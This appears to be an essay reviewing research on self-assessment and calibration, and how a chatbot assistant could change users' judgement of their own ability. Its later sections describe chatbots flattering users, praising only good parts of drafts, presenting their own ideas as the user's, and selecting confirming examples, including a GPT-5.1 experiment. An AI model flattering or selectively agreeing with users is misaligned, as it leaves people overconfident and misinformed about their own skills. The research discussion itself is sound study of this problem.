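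Zell and colleagues regard the percentile format as the least ambiguous evidence of bias, but it can mislead in the same way. If each driver names the middle of the group they most likely belong to, the 200 accident-free drivers say "83rd percentile" and the other 100 say "17th". The average answer is the 61st percentile, even though everyone has reasoned correctly.

There is a limit to how much this argument can excuse. If a share *x* of a group believes it has at least a chance *q* of being in the top share *y*, those beliefs can be rational only if

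*q* × *x* ≤ *y*

In a 1977 survey, 94% of the faculty at the University of Nebraska rated themselves above-average teachers. If they meant "above the median", they could all be rational as long as none of them needed to be more than about 53% sure to say so. In Svenson's 1981 study, 82.5% of American participants placed their driving skill in the top 30%, which is harder to justify. They could all be rational only if they were willing to give that answer when as little as 36% sure. Svenson didn't ask how sure they were, so we don't know whether they were rational.

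Better-than-average ratings could come from rational inference, but two findings don't fit this explanation. Zell and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers described the "average person" using ratings that participants had earlier given themselves, and the participants still rated themselves as better. People also rate randomly chosen strangers as above average, so part of the effect may come from comparing any individual with an anonymous group.

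### Experiments that could detect an error

*Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?* (Benoît, Dubra and Moore, 2013) describes two experiments designed to avoid the objection. In the first, 129 people recruited through Carnegie Mellon University saw sample questions from an easy quiz on mathematics and logic. Before taking the quiz, they chose whether to try to win $10 by scoring well enough or by drawing a blue chip from a bag.

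| Bet on own score | Alternative | Chose their own score | Most that could rationally do so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 50% draw | 74% | 100% |
| Top half | 60% draw | 64% | 83% |
| Top 30% | 50% draw | 52% | 60% |

The first row shows the better-than-average effect, and all three rows are compatible with rational beliefs. The second row also shows that many people were not very sure of themselves, since a slightly better draw changed some of their minds.

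At least half of those who bet on placing in the top 30% on the quiz should have done so, but only 33% did. Benoît and colleagues calculate that a rational group would do this badly less than 1% of the time. However, the quiz was so easy that the cut-off for the top 30% was 19 out of 20. Thirty-three people scored exactly 19, but the top 30% had room for only 18 of them. People who assumed the quiz was a good measure of logical ability could have been right about their ability and still too sure of their rank.

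The second experiment is less exposed to this problem. Seventy-four students stated their chance of scoring in the top half, under a payment scheme that made honesty their best strategy. Their average answer was 67%. It should have been 50%, or just under 52% because of rounding, since half of a group ends up in the top half however arbitrary the quiz is.

Most of the excess came from students who had done fairly well on a five-question practice quiz. The 31 students with perfect practice scores gave themselves, on average, a 71% chance of finishing in the top half, and 71% of them did. The 36 who got three or four questions right gave themselves just under a 70% chance, but only about 40% of them finished in the top half.

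An easy quiz can also mislead reasonable people, because those who do well on the practice questions can't tell how much of their success comes from skill and how much from easy questions. Benoît and colleagues tried to limit this by telling people how earlier groups had scored. In the first experiment, only half of the participants saw those scores, and seeing them made no difference to their bets. This suggests misjudging the quiz's difficulty was not the main cause of the better-than-average effect in that experiment.

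A more serious worry is that people may have claimed more confidence than they had. In the second experiment, exaggerating by 30 percentage points cost a student less than 54 cents on average, and many people like betting on themselves. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* (Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli, 2020) tested this with 610 students in Amsterdam and Munich. One group chose between betting on their quiz rank and entering a lottery, as before. The other group chose between betting on their quiz rank and betting on their earlier performance in a memory task, which the researchers adjusted to offer the same odds as the lottery, so these students were betting on themselves either way.

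The average stated chance of being in the top half was 64.2% with the lottery and 54.5% with the memory task. So at least 68% of what looked like overconfidence in the first group was deliberate overstatement. The remaining 4.5 points above 50% were statistically reliable but small, and some of that may also be overstatement, because people might enjoy betting on a finished memory task less than on a quiz still to come. *Unpacking Overconfident Behavior* (2022) also found that people's bets reflect their tastes as well as their beliefs. In its first study, people's beliefs were underconfident, but they liked uncertain bets enough that their behaviour looked neither over- nor underconfident.

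Other suitable tests have had mixed results. Benoît, Dubra and Moore list two that found overplacement and two that didn't, one of them by Moore and Healy. Grieco and Hogarth found no overplacement in four experiments that included both easy and hard tasks. People seem likely to overplace themselves somewhat on easy tasks, but probably by much less than the usual ratings suggest.

### Easy tasks and hard tasks

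The better-than-average effect can reverse on hard tasks, a pattern psychologists call the worse-than-average effect. Most people think they are worse than average at juggling, for example. In seven samples that rated both easy and hard abilities, Zell and colleagues found an effect of 1.10 for the easy ones and −0.52 for the hard ones.

Overestimation, by contrast, is greater on hard tasks, as in Moore and Healy's trivia quizzes. Merkle calls this pattern, known as the hard–easy effect, ubiquitous in research on confidence.

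Moore and Healy explain both patterns with the single assumption that people know only roughly how well they did and even less about how others did. Suppose a student expects a typical score of 5 on a ten-question quiz, but the quiz is easy and everyone gets 9. She is fairly sure she did well, so her estimate of her own score might rise from 5 to 8.6. Her success also suggests that the quiz was easy for others, but she may have been lucky or good at it, so her estimate of their scores might rise only to 7.4. She has underestimated her own score by 0.4 points and overplaced herself relative to others by 1.2.

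If the quiz is hard and everyone gets 1, she uses the same reasoning to estimate 1.4 for herself and 2.6 for the others. She overestimates her score by 0.4 points and underplaces herself by 1.2.

Moore and Healy's data fit this account. Before each quiz, their students expected an average of 5.36 points for themselves and 5.36 for the other person, so they didn't start out feeling superior. They misjudged how they compared with the other person only after finding out how easy or hard the quiz was.

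The driver example can also produce the opposite result. If three equal-sized groups of drivers have yearly accident risks of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, two thirds of all drivers have an accident, and each of those drivers should put their chance of being above the median for safety at 37.5%.

But people don't always compare themselves with others reasonably. Moore and Healy cite a study in which participants gave themselves, on average, a 6% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon. Ties aside, the average should have been 50%. Participants seem to have thought about how little they knew and neglected that their opponent knew just as little. This neglect would also help explain why direct comparisons produce a larger effect than separate ratings of oneself and others, a difference that Moore and Healy say their theory can't account for.

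### Traits that people define for themselves

"Good driver" can mean careful, quick or skilled at parking. If cautious people judge driving by caution and fast drivers judge it by control at speed, everyone can be better than average by their own standard. Zell and colleagues cite several studies that found a larger effect for vague or abstract traits and for traits that nobody can check. This may be why the effect is larger for personality traits than for abilities.

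Describing the comparison person more precisely doesn't seem to reduce the effect. It was 0.81 in studies that specified who the other person was, such as a student of the same age at the same school, and 0.65 in those that didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Specifying the task is probably more useful, for instance by asking people how their score on a particular grammar test compares with other people's.

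### What a rise in the ratings can show

Suppose a charity's staff use a chatbot for three months, and the share who call themselves better-than-average writers rises from 60% to 75%. They may have learned from the chatbot and overtaken people at other charities. They may also have changed what they mean by "writer", from someone who can draft a page alone to someone who can get a good page finished. In that case, they are rating how well they write with the chatbot, and their view of their unaided ability may not have changed.

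The staff's ratings may instead have risen because writing became easier. Moore and Healy note that new drivers tend to think they are worse than average, while experienced drivers tend to think they are better, even though other drivers gain experience too. If the staff had been ranking themselves too low compared with others because they found writing hard, the rise could make their ratings more accurate.

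A randomized experiment can show that a chatbot caused the rise in self-ratings. If the researchers also know that the chatbot left skill unchanged, the two groups can't both be right on average about where they stand. But the group with the higher self-ratings could be more accurate.

Researchers can learn somewhat more by asking everyone in a defined group for their chance of scoring in the top half on a specified test. If people know how hard the test is for others and answer honestly, the average should be 50%, so a rise from 50% to 65% would mean that members had started, on average, to overestimate their standing in the group. Researchers would still need members' actual ranks to tell which of them are wrong, or whether any one person has become worse at judging their own standing.

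## What feedback does to self-assessment: experiments without AI

People learn how good they are at something largely by seeing how their attempts turn out. Psychologists distinguish several kinds of feedback. With outcome feedback, people learn whether an answer was right. Performance feedback summarizes many answers, as in "when you said you were 90% sure, you were right 70% of the time". Lessons about the subject, which some researchers call environmental feedback, include nothing about the learner's own record but can still change how sure the learner feels.

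### Frequent, prompt and unambiguous outcomes

Weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, described results from US forecasting programmes and concluded that forecasters can give calibrated probabilities.

Forecasters get a lot of outcomes, which matters because overconfidence is easy to miss in a small sample. If the writer from the first section says "80%" about corrections that are right only 60% of the time, eight or more in a batch of ten will still be right about one time in six, and the writer could reasonably conclude that 80% was accurate. In a batch of 100, 80 or more would be right less than once in ten thousand batches. Someone who forecasts rain every day collects 100 outcomes in just over three months, while a charity that sends out twelve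 funding applications a year needs more than eight years.

Weather forecasters also learn the outcome within a day or so and have written down what they expected. Without such a record, people who learn the answer tend to think they knew it all along, which psychologists call hindsight bias. It is also usually clear whether it rained, whereas a good funding application can fail just because the money ran out.

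Racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players also get timely feedback and are very well calibrated, according to *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024). Intelligence analysts rarely get such feedback. But a lack of feedback doesn't always lead to overconfidence. An analysis of more than 2,000 intelligence forecasts found that the analysts were underconfident.

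Comparing professions can't show that feedback caused the differences between them. Bad bettors may run out of money and quit, and weather forecasters can consult long records of past rainfall. Forecasters are also judging the weather rather than themselves, so it is easier for them to accept that they were wrong. Training experiments at least avoid the problem of people leaving the profession because they do badly.

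### Feedback mostly changes how confident people are overall

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, gave people 11 sessions of 200 questions each. After every session, people received detailed feedback, including a personal calibration graph that an experimenter discussed with them for five to ten minutes. Calibration improved considerably, but nearly all of the improvement came right after the first round of feedback. Resolution, which reflects how well people's ratings separate right answers from wrong ones, did not improve. This looks more like learning a simple rule, such as "give lower numbers", than learning to notice when one is wrong.

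In *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, Stone and Opel (2000) compared performance feedback with teaching. They showed 84 students who knew little about art history 100 slides of artworks and asked for the probability that each came from the later of two periods. One group then got a calibration graph of their own answers and a few minutes of advice, mostly to avoid extreme ratings. Another group heard a 30-minute lecture on art history, and a control group did an unrelated task. Everyone then rated 100 new slides.

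| Training | Slides | Accuracy, before / after | Overconfidence in points, before / after | Resolution, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration graph | Hard | 56% / 58% | 19 / 11 | 0.048 / 0.039 |
| Lecture | Hard | 57% / 71% | 18 / 18 | 0.054 / 0.092 |
| None | Hard | 58% / 60% | 19 / 17 | 0.055 / 0.056 |
| Calibration graph | Easy | 73% / 75% | 4 / −2 | 0.106 / 0.116 |
| Lecture | Easy | 74% / 81% | 4 / 11 | 0.109 / 0.141 |
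| None | Easy | 75% / 79% | 5 / 2 | 0.112 / 0.135 |

On the hard slides, the calibration graph reduced overconfidence by 8 points, clearly more than in the control group, but did not improve resolution. On the easy slides, where people had shown little overconfidence, the graph made them slightly underconfident, though their change was not reliably different from the control group's.

The lecture improved resolution on the hard slides, but part of that improvement came from knowing more art history. Resolution here measures how well people told later works from earlier ones, not how well they told their own right answers from their wrong ones.

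More worryingly, the lecture nearly tripled overconfidence on the easy slides, even though the hard–easy effect implies that better accuracy should have reduced it. Average confidence (accuracy plus overconfidence) rose by about 15 points on the hard slides, where accuracy rose by 14, and by about 14 points on the easy slides, where accuracy rose by 7. The lecture seems to have raised people's confidence by roughly the same amount regardless of how much they had learned.

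Kelly and Mandel found a similar limit to calibration training in professionals. Seventy Canadian intelligence analysts took a commercial course lasting three to four hours. It included repeated tests, feedback on each, and techniques such as imagining that an answer is wrong and explaining why. Before and after the course, the analysts answered 20 true-or-false questions about the populations of large cities. For 20 other cities, they gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained the population.

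The analysts were badly overconfident on the ranges before the course and much less so afterwards. They were already underconfident on the true-or-false questions, and became more so. Whether the course appeared to help or harm therefore depended on the type of question. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course taught analysts to be less confident, not to monitor themselves better. They had no control group, but practice alone seems unlikely to improve one kind of answer and worsen the other. The course materials also covered overconfidence much more than underconfidence.

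People also adjust their confidence in response to false feedback. In the experiments in *Influencing Confidence*, participants judged which of two IKEA products cost more and rated how sure they were, for 50 pairs. Those falsely told that their ratings showed underconfidence gave higher ratings on the next 50 pairs, and those falsely told that they were overconfident gave lower ones. The feedback also changed their calibration and Brier scores, although they knew no more about prices than before. So feedback can only calibrate people if it is accurate, which is relevant to the effects of flattery from a chatbot.

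### Telling right answers from wrong ones is harder to train

Haddara and Rahnev (2022), in *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition*, ran two experiments with 518 people in total. About half got feedback on whether they were right after every trial of a perceptual task, and the rest got none. Even after seven days of training, feedback had no effect on task performance or metacognitive sensitivity, but it improved people's calibration and reduced their bias towards one response. Haddara and Rahnev infer that feedback lets people adjust their strategy but doesn't directly strengthen the underlying skill.

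Getting better at a task doesn't necessarily make people better at judging their own performance either. In *Metacognitive Confidence Increases with, but Does Not Determine, Visual Perceptual Learning*, people's accuracy and confidence rose together as they practised, but their metacognitive sensitivity (how well their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones) stayed about the same.

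*Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training* (Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known evidence that training can do more. Sixty-one people recruited online judged which of two images was brighter and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The program adjusted the brightness to keep everyone near 75% correct, so that changes in skill would not distort the results. Over eight training sessions with 2,160 trials, 29 people earned points for how well their confidence matched their accuracy, and the other 32 earned points for how well they judged brightness.

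The first group's calibration and metacognitive efficiency (the ratio meta-*d′*/*d′*) improved. The second group's calibration got worse. The first group also improved on a memory test they had not trained for, and Carpenter and colleagues concluded that training might improve people's self-monitoring in general.

In *Metacognitive Improvement* (2022), Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues found two problems with this. The first session, which served as the baseline, offered no points for good ratings, and rewards alone can raise confidence. The scoring also changed what the ratings meant. At first, the scale ran from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence", and on a two-option question very low confidence naturally means a guess, with a 50% chance of being right. From the second session on, the scoring treated a rating of 1 as a 0% chance of being right, 2 as 33%, 3 as 67% and 4 as 100%.

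Suppose someone is right 75% of the time and rates their confidence in every answer as 2. With scores equal to one minus the Brier score, they average 0.64. If they switch to rating every answer 3, their average rises to 0.81, even though they still can't tell which answers are wrong. The same switch would raise their score on a memory test that used the same scale, so it could also explain much of the apparent transfer.

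Carpenter and colleagues had considered whether higher confidence ratings could explain their results. Their simulations showed that a general rise in confidence improves the calibration score but should slightly lower metacognitive efficiency, whereas efficiency had risen in their experiment. Rouy and colleagues reply that people who use only the top of the scale have fewer boundaries between ratings to keep consistent, which could raise efficiency artificially.

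The timing of the improvement supports Rouy and colleagues. When they reanalysed the original data, the trained group's advantage in efficiency appeared abruptly at the start of training and did not grow reliably after that. They then repeated the training with rewards in every session and a scale that ran from 50% to 100%, and found no gain in efficiency compared with the original control group. Their new data were about six times as likely if the training had no effect as if it had one.

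This replication, though, analyzed only 18 of the 69 people who finished at least the first session, and it took its comparison group from the earlier study. The replication is good reason to doubt the original finding, but it doesn't show that such training can't work.

Feedback on individual answers can fail even when it is detailed. In *Mending metacognitive illusions in JOLs*, Navarro-Báez, Bröder and Undorf (2026) studied judgements of learning (JOLs), people's predictions of whether they will remember something. People tend to expect to remember words in large print better than those in small print, although print size makes little or no difference. In four experiments, participants studied and recalled three lists of words. After each list, some saw which words they had recalled, next to their own predictions and sorted by print size. In two experiments, some also read an explanation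 of why large words feel easier to learn.

People who received either kind of feedback corrected the mistake no more than people who received none. In three of the four experiments, the mistake shrank with practice in every group, including the one without feedback. Navarro-Báez and colleagues conclude from earlier work that feedback on test performance seems to improve people's overall predictions but not their predictions for individual items.

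This fits with most of the other results. People who learn that they usually score lower than they think can lower their estimate for a whole test without finding a single mistake. To know which answers to doubt, they need some sign that distinguishes those answers from the rest, and a list of past results often doesn't contain one.

### Exams and beginners

Classrooms are a harder test than quizzes about city populations because students care about their grades. In *Training Metacognition in the Classroom* (2011), Miller and Geraci had college students predict their exam grades throughout a semester. Most predictions were too high, especially among students with low grades. In the first study, students could earn extra credit for accurate predictions but got little feedback, and their predictions did not improve. In the second, students got more concrete feedback, and the low performers'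 predictions became more accurate.

Their exam scores did not rise, so the gain can't have come from grades moving closer to optimistic predictions. This is worth checking in any study of low scorers, because regression to the mean can raise their scores on the next exam, which shrinks their overestimation even if they predict the same grade.

Ryvkin, Krajč and Ortmann also reported, in *Are the Unskilled Doomed to Remain Unaware?* (2012), that people with low scores can become better calibrated when they get feedback. This is compatible with the dual burden Kruger and Dunning proposed. If people can't see their own mistakes, a grade gives them information they couldn't have produced themselves.

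But prompt, clear feedback doesn't keep beginners calibrated at every stage. In *Overconfidence Among Beginners* (2018), Sanchez and Dunning had people learn to diagnose imaginary zombie diseases from symptoms that were only partly reliable, with feedback after each patient. Participants were not overconfident at first, but after just a few patients their confidence rose well above their accuracy. Their confidence then levelled off while their accuracy slowly improved, and began to climb again towards the end.

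Sanchez and Dunning traced the early surge to people forming theories from very few cases. Someone who sees two patients with a fever and the same disease may decide that fever is the key, and feel that they have worked out the task. The problem is mainly that people read too much into the little feedback they have. Sanchez and Dunning also found a similar pattern in American surveys of financial knowledge, where young adults' self-ratings rose much faster with age than their test scores did. Those surveys compared people of different ages rather than following the same people over time, so generational differences might explain some of the pattern.

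A study of beginners could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on when it measured them. If people became more overconfident during their first week with a new tool, that might be an ordinary stage of learning.

### Forgetting bad news

People may also understand feedback but fail to keep it in mind. In *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs* (2020), Zimmermann gave people an intelligence test and then told them whether they had ranked above or below each of three randomly chosen members of their group. Some people estimated their rank soon afterwards and others a month later. Bad news lowered people's estimates at first, but this effect faded, while good news still affected estimates after a month.

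This is strong evidence because the comparison people were chosen at random, so two people of equal ability could get different news by luck. Zimmermann also found that people recalled bad news less well than good news, which suggests that memory was at least part of the cause. Incentives for accurate beliefs reduced the bias, so people had probably not lost the information permanently.

In *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory* (2022), Huffman, Raymond and Shvets found a similar pattern among managers who competed repeatedly for bonuses based on their rank and learned their rank each time. The managers still predicted better results than they got. They also remembered their past results as better than they had been, and those with rosier memories tended to make more overconfident predictions.

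This shows that overconfidence can survive years of frequent, clear feedback that people have good reason to care about. It is weaker evidence that distorted memories cause the overconfidence, because the memories were not randomly assigned. A manager who expects to do well might fill gaps in memory with good results, in which case overconfidence would be distorting the memories.

Other experiments suggest that people accept bad news quite readily, at least in the short run. *Good News and Bad News Are Still News* (Coutts, 2019) compared how people revised their beliefs about their own performance, about outcomes that affected their earnings, and about matters in which they had no stake. The patterns were similar in all three cases, and people's final beliefs were close to what probability theory prescribes. If people deviated from probability theory in the same way even when they had no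 stake, a wish to feel good about themselves can't be the main reason they deviated.

In the first of the IKEA experiments, telling people that they had done badly lowered their confidence, but telling them that they had done very well did not raise it. The 330 people in *Domain-specific updating of metacognitive self-beliefs* (2025) expressed much less confidence in their abilities after taking tests of memory, vision and general knowledge. That drop may have been too large or too small, but these people did not ignore signs of weakness.

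People who underestimate themselves can also become more accurate. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, a study of how people decide when to rely on external reminders, participants underestimated themselves by 14.5 points before the task and by 6.3 points after it. Their estimates became more accurate whether or not they got feedback.

These findings are easier to reconcile if the bias lies mainly in what people remember. Zimmermann's participants also responded to bad news at first, and most of the experiments that found even-handed updating measured beliefs in the same session as the feedback. Someone who checks their calibration once and never looks at the results again may return to their original self-assessment, so keeping a written record of past scores seems sensible. It would probably also help people track how well they work with a chatbot.

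### How far the gains travel and how long they last

Training on one kind of question helps only somewhat with others. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found modest improvement on several related tasks and none on two others, and the pattern was the same with three training sessions instead of eleven. The intelligence analysts who improved more on the ranges did not tend to improve more on the true-or-false questions (correlation −0.06), even though both were about city populations. The main evidence for wider transfer comes from the memory test that Carpenter and colleagues used, but the change in scoring makes that evidence hard to interpret.

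Poor transfer would make sense if people mainly learn to raise or lower their ratings. A rule such as "take off ten points" corrects their ratings where they are ten points too confident but can make them less accurate elsewhere. A person who learns it on hard questions may become underconfident on easy ones. Similarly, someone whose work suddenly becomes easier might need to unlearn an adjustment that used to be right.

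Zhai, Yang and colleagues combined 46 articles with 5,618 participants in *Impact of Cognitive Training on Metacognitive Abilities*. Training improved bias by 0.49 standard deviations, metacognitive sensitivity by 0.33 and metacognitive efficiency by 0.62. The first two results fit the pattern in the individual experiments, but the improvement in efficiency doesn't. The programmes ranged from perceptual training to mindfulness and reading lessons, so these averages don't isolate the effect of feedback. Pooling studies also can't remove a scoring problem like the one Rouy and colleagues identified.

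Zhai and colleagues found that a programme's results depended on whether it included feedback, but not on its length. This agrees with the gains that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff saw after a single session.

There is much less evidence on how long the gains last. Stone and Opel retested their students within a single two-hour visit. Half of the intelligence analysts took the second test within about a day of finishing the course. Carpenter and colleagues usually held their final session within a few days of the end of training. Zimmermann's result shows that the effect of bad news can fade within a month, but his participants got only one round of feedback and no training in how to use it. It is still an open question whether people stay calibrated after months without feedback.

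## Models of how an assistant could change self-assessment

An assistant changes much of the feedback people get while they work. It could lead them to overestimate their unaided ability by making tasks feel easy, producing successes they credit to themselves, preventing mistakes they would have learned from, or praising them. It could also make their self-assessments more accurate, or too low. Most of the evidence for these mechanisms comes from experiments without chatbots.

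### Four routes to overestimation

**Fluency.** People partly judge how well they understand something by how hard it feels. If the charity worker gets stuck explaining a budget, that is a sign they don't understand it. If a chatbot writes the explanation, they don't get that sign. According to *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), people take ease of processing as evidence of accuracy even when the ease is artificial. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) argues that fluency also feels like understanding, so students rate highly the features of AI tutors that spare them useful struggle.

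The confidence people pick up from a chatbot's prose can change how they see their ability only if confidence in single answers feeds into their overall self-estimate. Rouault, Dayan and Fleming (2019), in *Forming global estimates of self-performance from local confidence*, found that it does. In one experiment, 46 people alternated between two tasks, each judging which of two boxes held more dots, and then chose the task they thought they had done better on. When neither task came with feedback, their confidence ratings predicted the choice, and their accuracy did not improve the prediction. The participants had no help with their answers, so we can only infer that confidence picked up from a chatbot works the same way.

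**Self-credit.** Users may count the assistant's successes as their own, as some experiments on web search suggest. Poor memory could contribute. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), people were worse at remembering who had produced an idea or a text when AI had been involved, and they overestimated how well they remembered. This confusion could also lead people to credit the AI with their own ideas, so it doesn't by itself show that they take too much credit.

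In *What to Blame?*, Coutts, Gerhards and Murad (2024) gave people feedback that combined their own ability with a teammate's. People gave good results more weight than bad ones, which inflated their view of both themselves and the teammate. When a random factor replaced the teammate, the bias disappeared. The university's summary, *New study shows how we distort our beliefs about others for convenience* (2024), calls the replacement a "virtual robot" and quotes Murad as saying that overconfidence seems to be less of a problem when people work with an AI tool. The experiment offers only weak support for that claim, because a random factor, unlike an AI tool, doesn't write text that people could mistake for their own.

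**Missing errors.** If a chatbot fixes a writer's faulty sentence before anyone sees it, the writer never learns of the mistake. This need not raise the writer's estimate of their own ability. Rouault and colleagues found that people rated their performance lower without feedback than with it, although they did equally well. But the writer loses a chance to make the estimate more accurate. In the study, longer practice made people better at telling which task they were doing better on only when they got feedback. Each block had at most ten trials per task, so these results are weak evidence about the effects of months of work.

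A person's self-estimate can also become wrong when their skill changes and the estimate doesn't. For example, if someone correctly believes they succeed 60% of the time, and disuse lowers their success rate to 50%, they will overestimate it by 10 points until they update their belief.

Selective feedback can mislead people even if all of it is true. Katyal, Huys and colleagues (2025), in *Distorted learning from local metacognition supports transdiagnostic underconfidence*, ran two experiments with 508 people in total. An "auditor" told participants whether they were right on about 10 of the 40 answers in each block. In some blocks roughly nine of the checked answers were right, and in others roughly nine were wrong. The program kept accuracy near 71% throughout, but people thought they had got more answers right after mostly positive feedback than after mostly negative feedback, by about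 1.8 standard deviations. A chatbot that praises the good sentences in a user's draft and ignores the weak ones also gives selective feedback.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that 37.5% of chatbot messages in a set of extreme cases ascribed grand significance to the user. Recognizing flattery may not fully protect people from its effects. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people enjoyed flattery from a computer even when they knew it was insincere. However, enjoying flattery does not necessarily mean that people think they are more skilled.

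Praise could also lead users to take credit for a chatbot's ideas. *Dead Cognitions* (Tuor, 2026) suggests that chatbots present their own ideas as the user's insights, which gradually makes users worse at judging what they contributed. The essay, which lists the chatbot Claude as a co-author, argues for this effect but doesn't measure anyone's self-assessment.

### Correction and humbling comparison

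A chatbot can also improve self-assessment if people try the task first and then ask it to find their mistakes. This gives them quick feedback on their own work, but the feedback only helps if the chatbot is usually right and doesn't flatter them.

The way an assistant gives help can also affect how well people judge their own understanding. Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, compared three ways for students to work with a language model. Students' perceived understanding matched their actual understanding most closely in a mode built around "future-self explanations", which was also more demanding. Guided hints produced the largest learning gains. So the design that teaches people the most may not be the one that best helps them judge how much they have learned.

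People may also think less of themselves after watching a chatbot do in seconds what takes them an hour. They may blame themselves for its failures too. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), participants considered harmful mistakes for which either a human or their teammate could have been responsible. They held the human more responsible when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person, even when they imagined being the human themselves.

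Comparison with AI can raise people's confidence in their own abilities as well as lower it. PsyPost describes experiments in which people saw identical jokes, pictures or poems, labelled as the work of either an AI or a person. Those who thought an AI had made them were more confident that they could do better, especially if they thought AI had little talent in that field. The effect may reverse for people who are impressed by AI.

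### How much credit the user takes

Katyal and colleagues build on a model by Rouault and colleagues that describes a person's belief about their own success rate with a Beta distribution. This is a curve over rates from 0 to 1, and two numbers, *a* and *b*, set its shape. Its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Every success the person hears about adds 1 to *a*, and every failure adds 1 to *b*. Without feedback, confidence takes the place of the outcome, so an answer given at 80% confidence adds 0.8 to *a* and 0.2 to *b*. The same calculation can therefore describe how real results, praise, or a feeling that the work went well changes the person's belief.

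Say the charity worker succeeds at 60% of writing tasks alone, and their belief is Beta(6,4), which has a mean of 0.60. They then do 40 tasks with the chatbot, and 36 of them (90%) bring signals of success. If the worker counts each signal at a weight of *w*, from 0 to 1, as evidence about their unaided ability, then

new mean = (6 + 36*w*)/(10 + 40*w*)

| Credit taken | New belief | Mean | Standard deviation |
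|---|---|---|---|
| Full (*w* = 1) | Beta(42,8) | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| A quarter (*w* = 0.25) | Beta(15,5) | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| None (*w* = 0) | Beta(6,4) | 0.60 | 0.15 |

Harm therefore depends on how much credit the user takes for each task as well as on the number of uses. Ten tasks with full credit shift the mean as much as forty with quarter credit, and a thousand with no credit don't shift it at all. Partial credit only slows the drift. After 400 tasks at quarter credit, the mean is 0.87 and still rising towards 0.90.

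With full credit, the worker also becomes more certain as their estimate becomes less accurate. The standard deviation falls from 0.15 to 0.05 while the mean moves 24 points away from the truth.

People may assign credit for successes differently from blame for failures. A worker who takes full credit for the 36 successes and blames the chatbot for the 4 failures ends at Beta(42,4), with a mean of 0.91. After the same 40 tasks, a worker who credits the chatbot with the successes and blames themselves for the failures ends at Beta(6,8), with a mean of 0.43.

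A rise in the mean isn't always an error. If working with the chatbot had taught the worker enough to succeed 75% of the time alone, quarter credit would have led to the right answer. If the worker had instead done the 40 tasks alone at the old success rate and the chatbot had marked them accurately, the belief would be Beta(30,20). The mean would still be 0.60, but the standard deviation would be only 0.07, so the worker would have good reason to be more confident in that estimate.

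### When the assistant agrees with the user

Sycophancy includes agreement as well as praise, and agreement can mislead even a perfectly rational user. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, imagine someone who has seen some evidence, settles on a hypothesis and tells a chatbot about it. An unbiased chatbot replies with examples from the world as it is, and the user gradually approaches the truth. A sycophantic one picks examples that would be typical if the user's hypothesis were true, and the user, not knowing this, treats them as independent evidence.

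Consider 100 people who each give hypothesis A a 60% chance and B a 40% chance. Sixty of them tell the chatbot "A" and forty tell it "B". Each gets one example, which can be of two kinds. The first kind turns up 80% of the time if A is true and 20% of the time if B is true. The chatbot picks the example as if the user's stated hypothesis were true. By Bayes' rule, the people who said A now believe it at 74% on average, and those who said B believe B at 61%. Both groups are surer of what they said, but the average belief in A across all 100 people is still 60%. Batista and Griffiths prove this in general:

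average of *p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) = *p*(*h* | *d*₀)

where *h* is any hypothesis, *d*₀ is the original evidence and *d*₁ is the chatbot's example. If the chatbot keeps supplying examples that fit the same hypothesis, the user becomes ever surer of it, whether or not it is true.

In a test of this idea, 557 people worked on a version of a classic puzzle. They saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, they stated a hypothesis and rated how likely it was to be right. Between rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave them a new sequence. The chatbot's instructions differed across five groups.

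| Chatbot's instructions | Found the rule | Change in confidence, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Give sequences that fit the user's hypothesis | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions on choosing sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Praise the user's thinking | 11.8% | – |
| Give sequences that contradict the hypothesis | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Give random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The ordinary chatbot affected people about as much as one told to confirm their guesses. People who got random sequences found the rule five times as often as those with the ordinary chatbot. The difference in discovery rates between confirming and contradicting sequences could be due to chance, and the difference between the ordinary chatbot and contradicting sequences was barely significant in a one-sided test. More people dropped out of the random group before giving a final rating (16%, against 2% in the confirming group),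 which may have distorted that group's measured fall in confidence.

Among these groups, praise seems to have mattered less than the choice of evidence, since people with the praising chatbot found the rule at least as often as those with the ordinary one. The puzzle also suits the theory unusually well, because most people guess something narrower than the true rule, such as "even numbers going up by two", and examples that fit their guess can never show that it is wrong.

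More importantly for self-assessment, people rated a hypothesis about numbers, not their own ability. The model would apply to ability if the hypothesis were "I write well" or "I write badly" and the chatbot offered examples to match. Agreement would then push people further towards whatever they already say about themselves. This could widen the spread of self-estimates without raising the average, whereas praise should raise nearly everyone's estimate.

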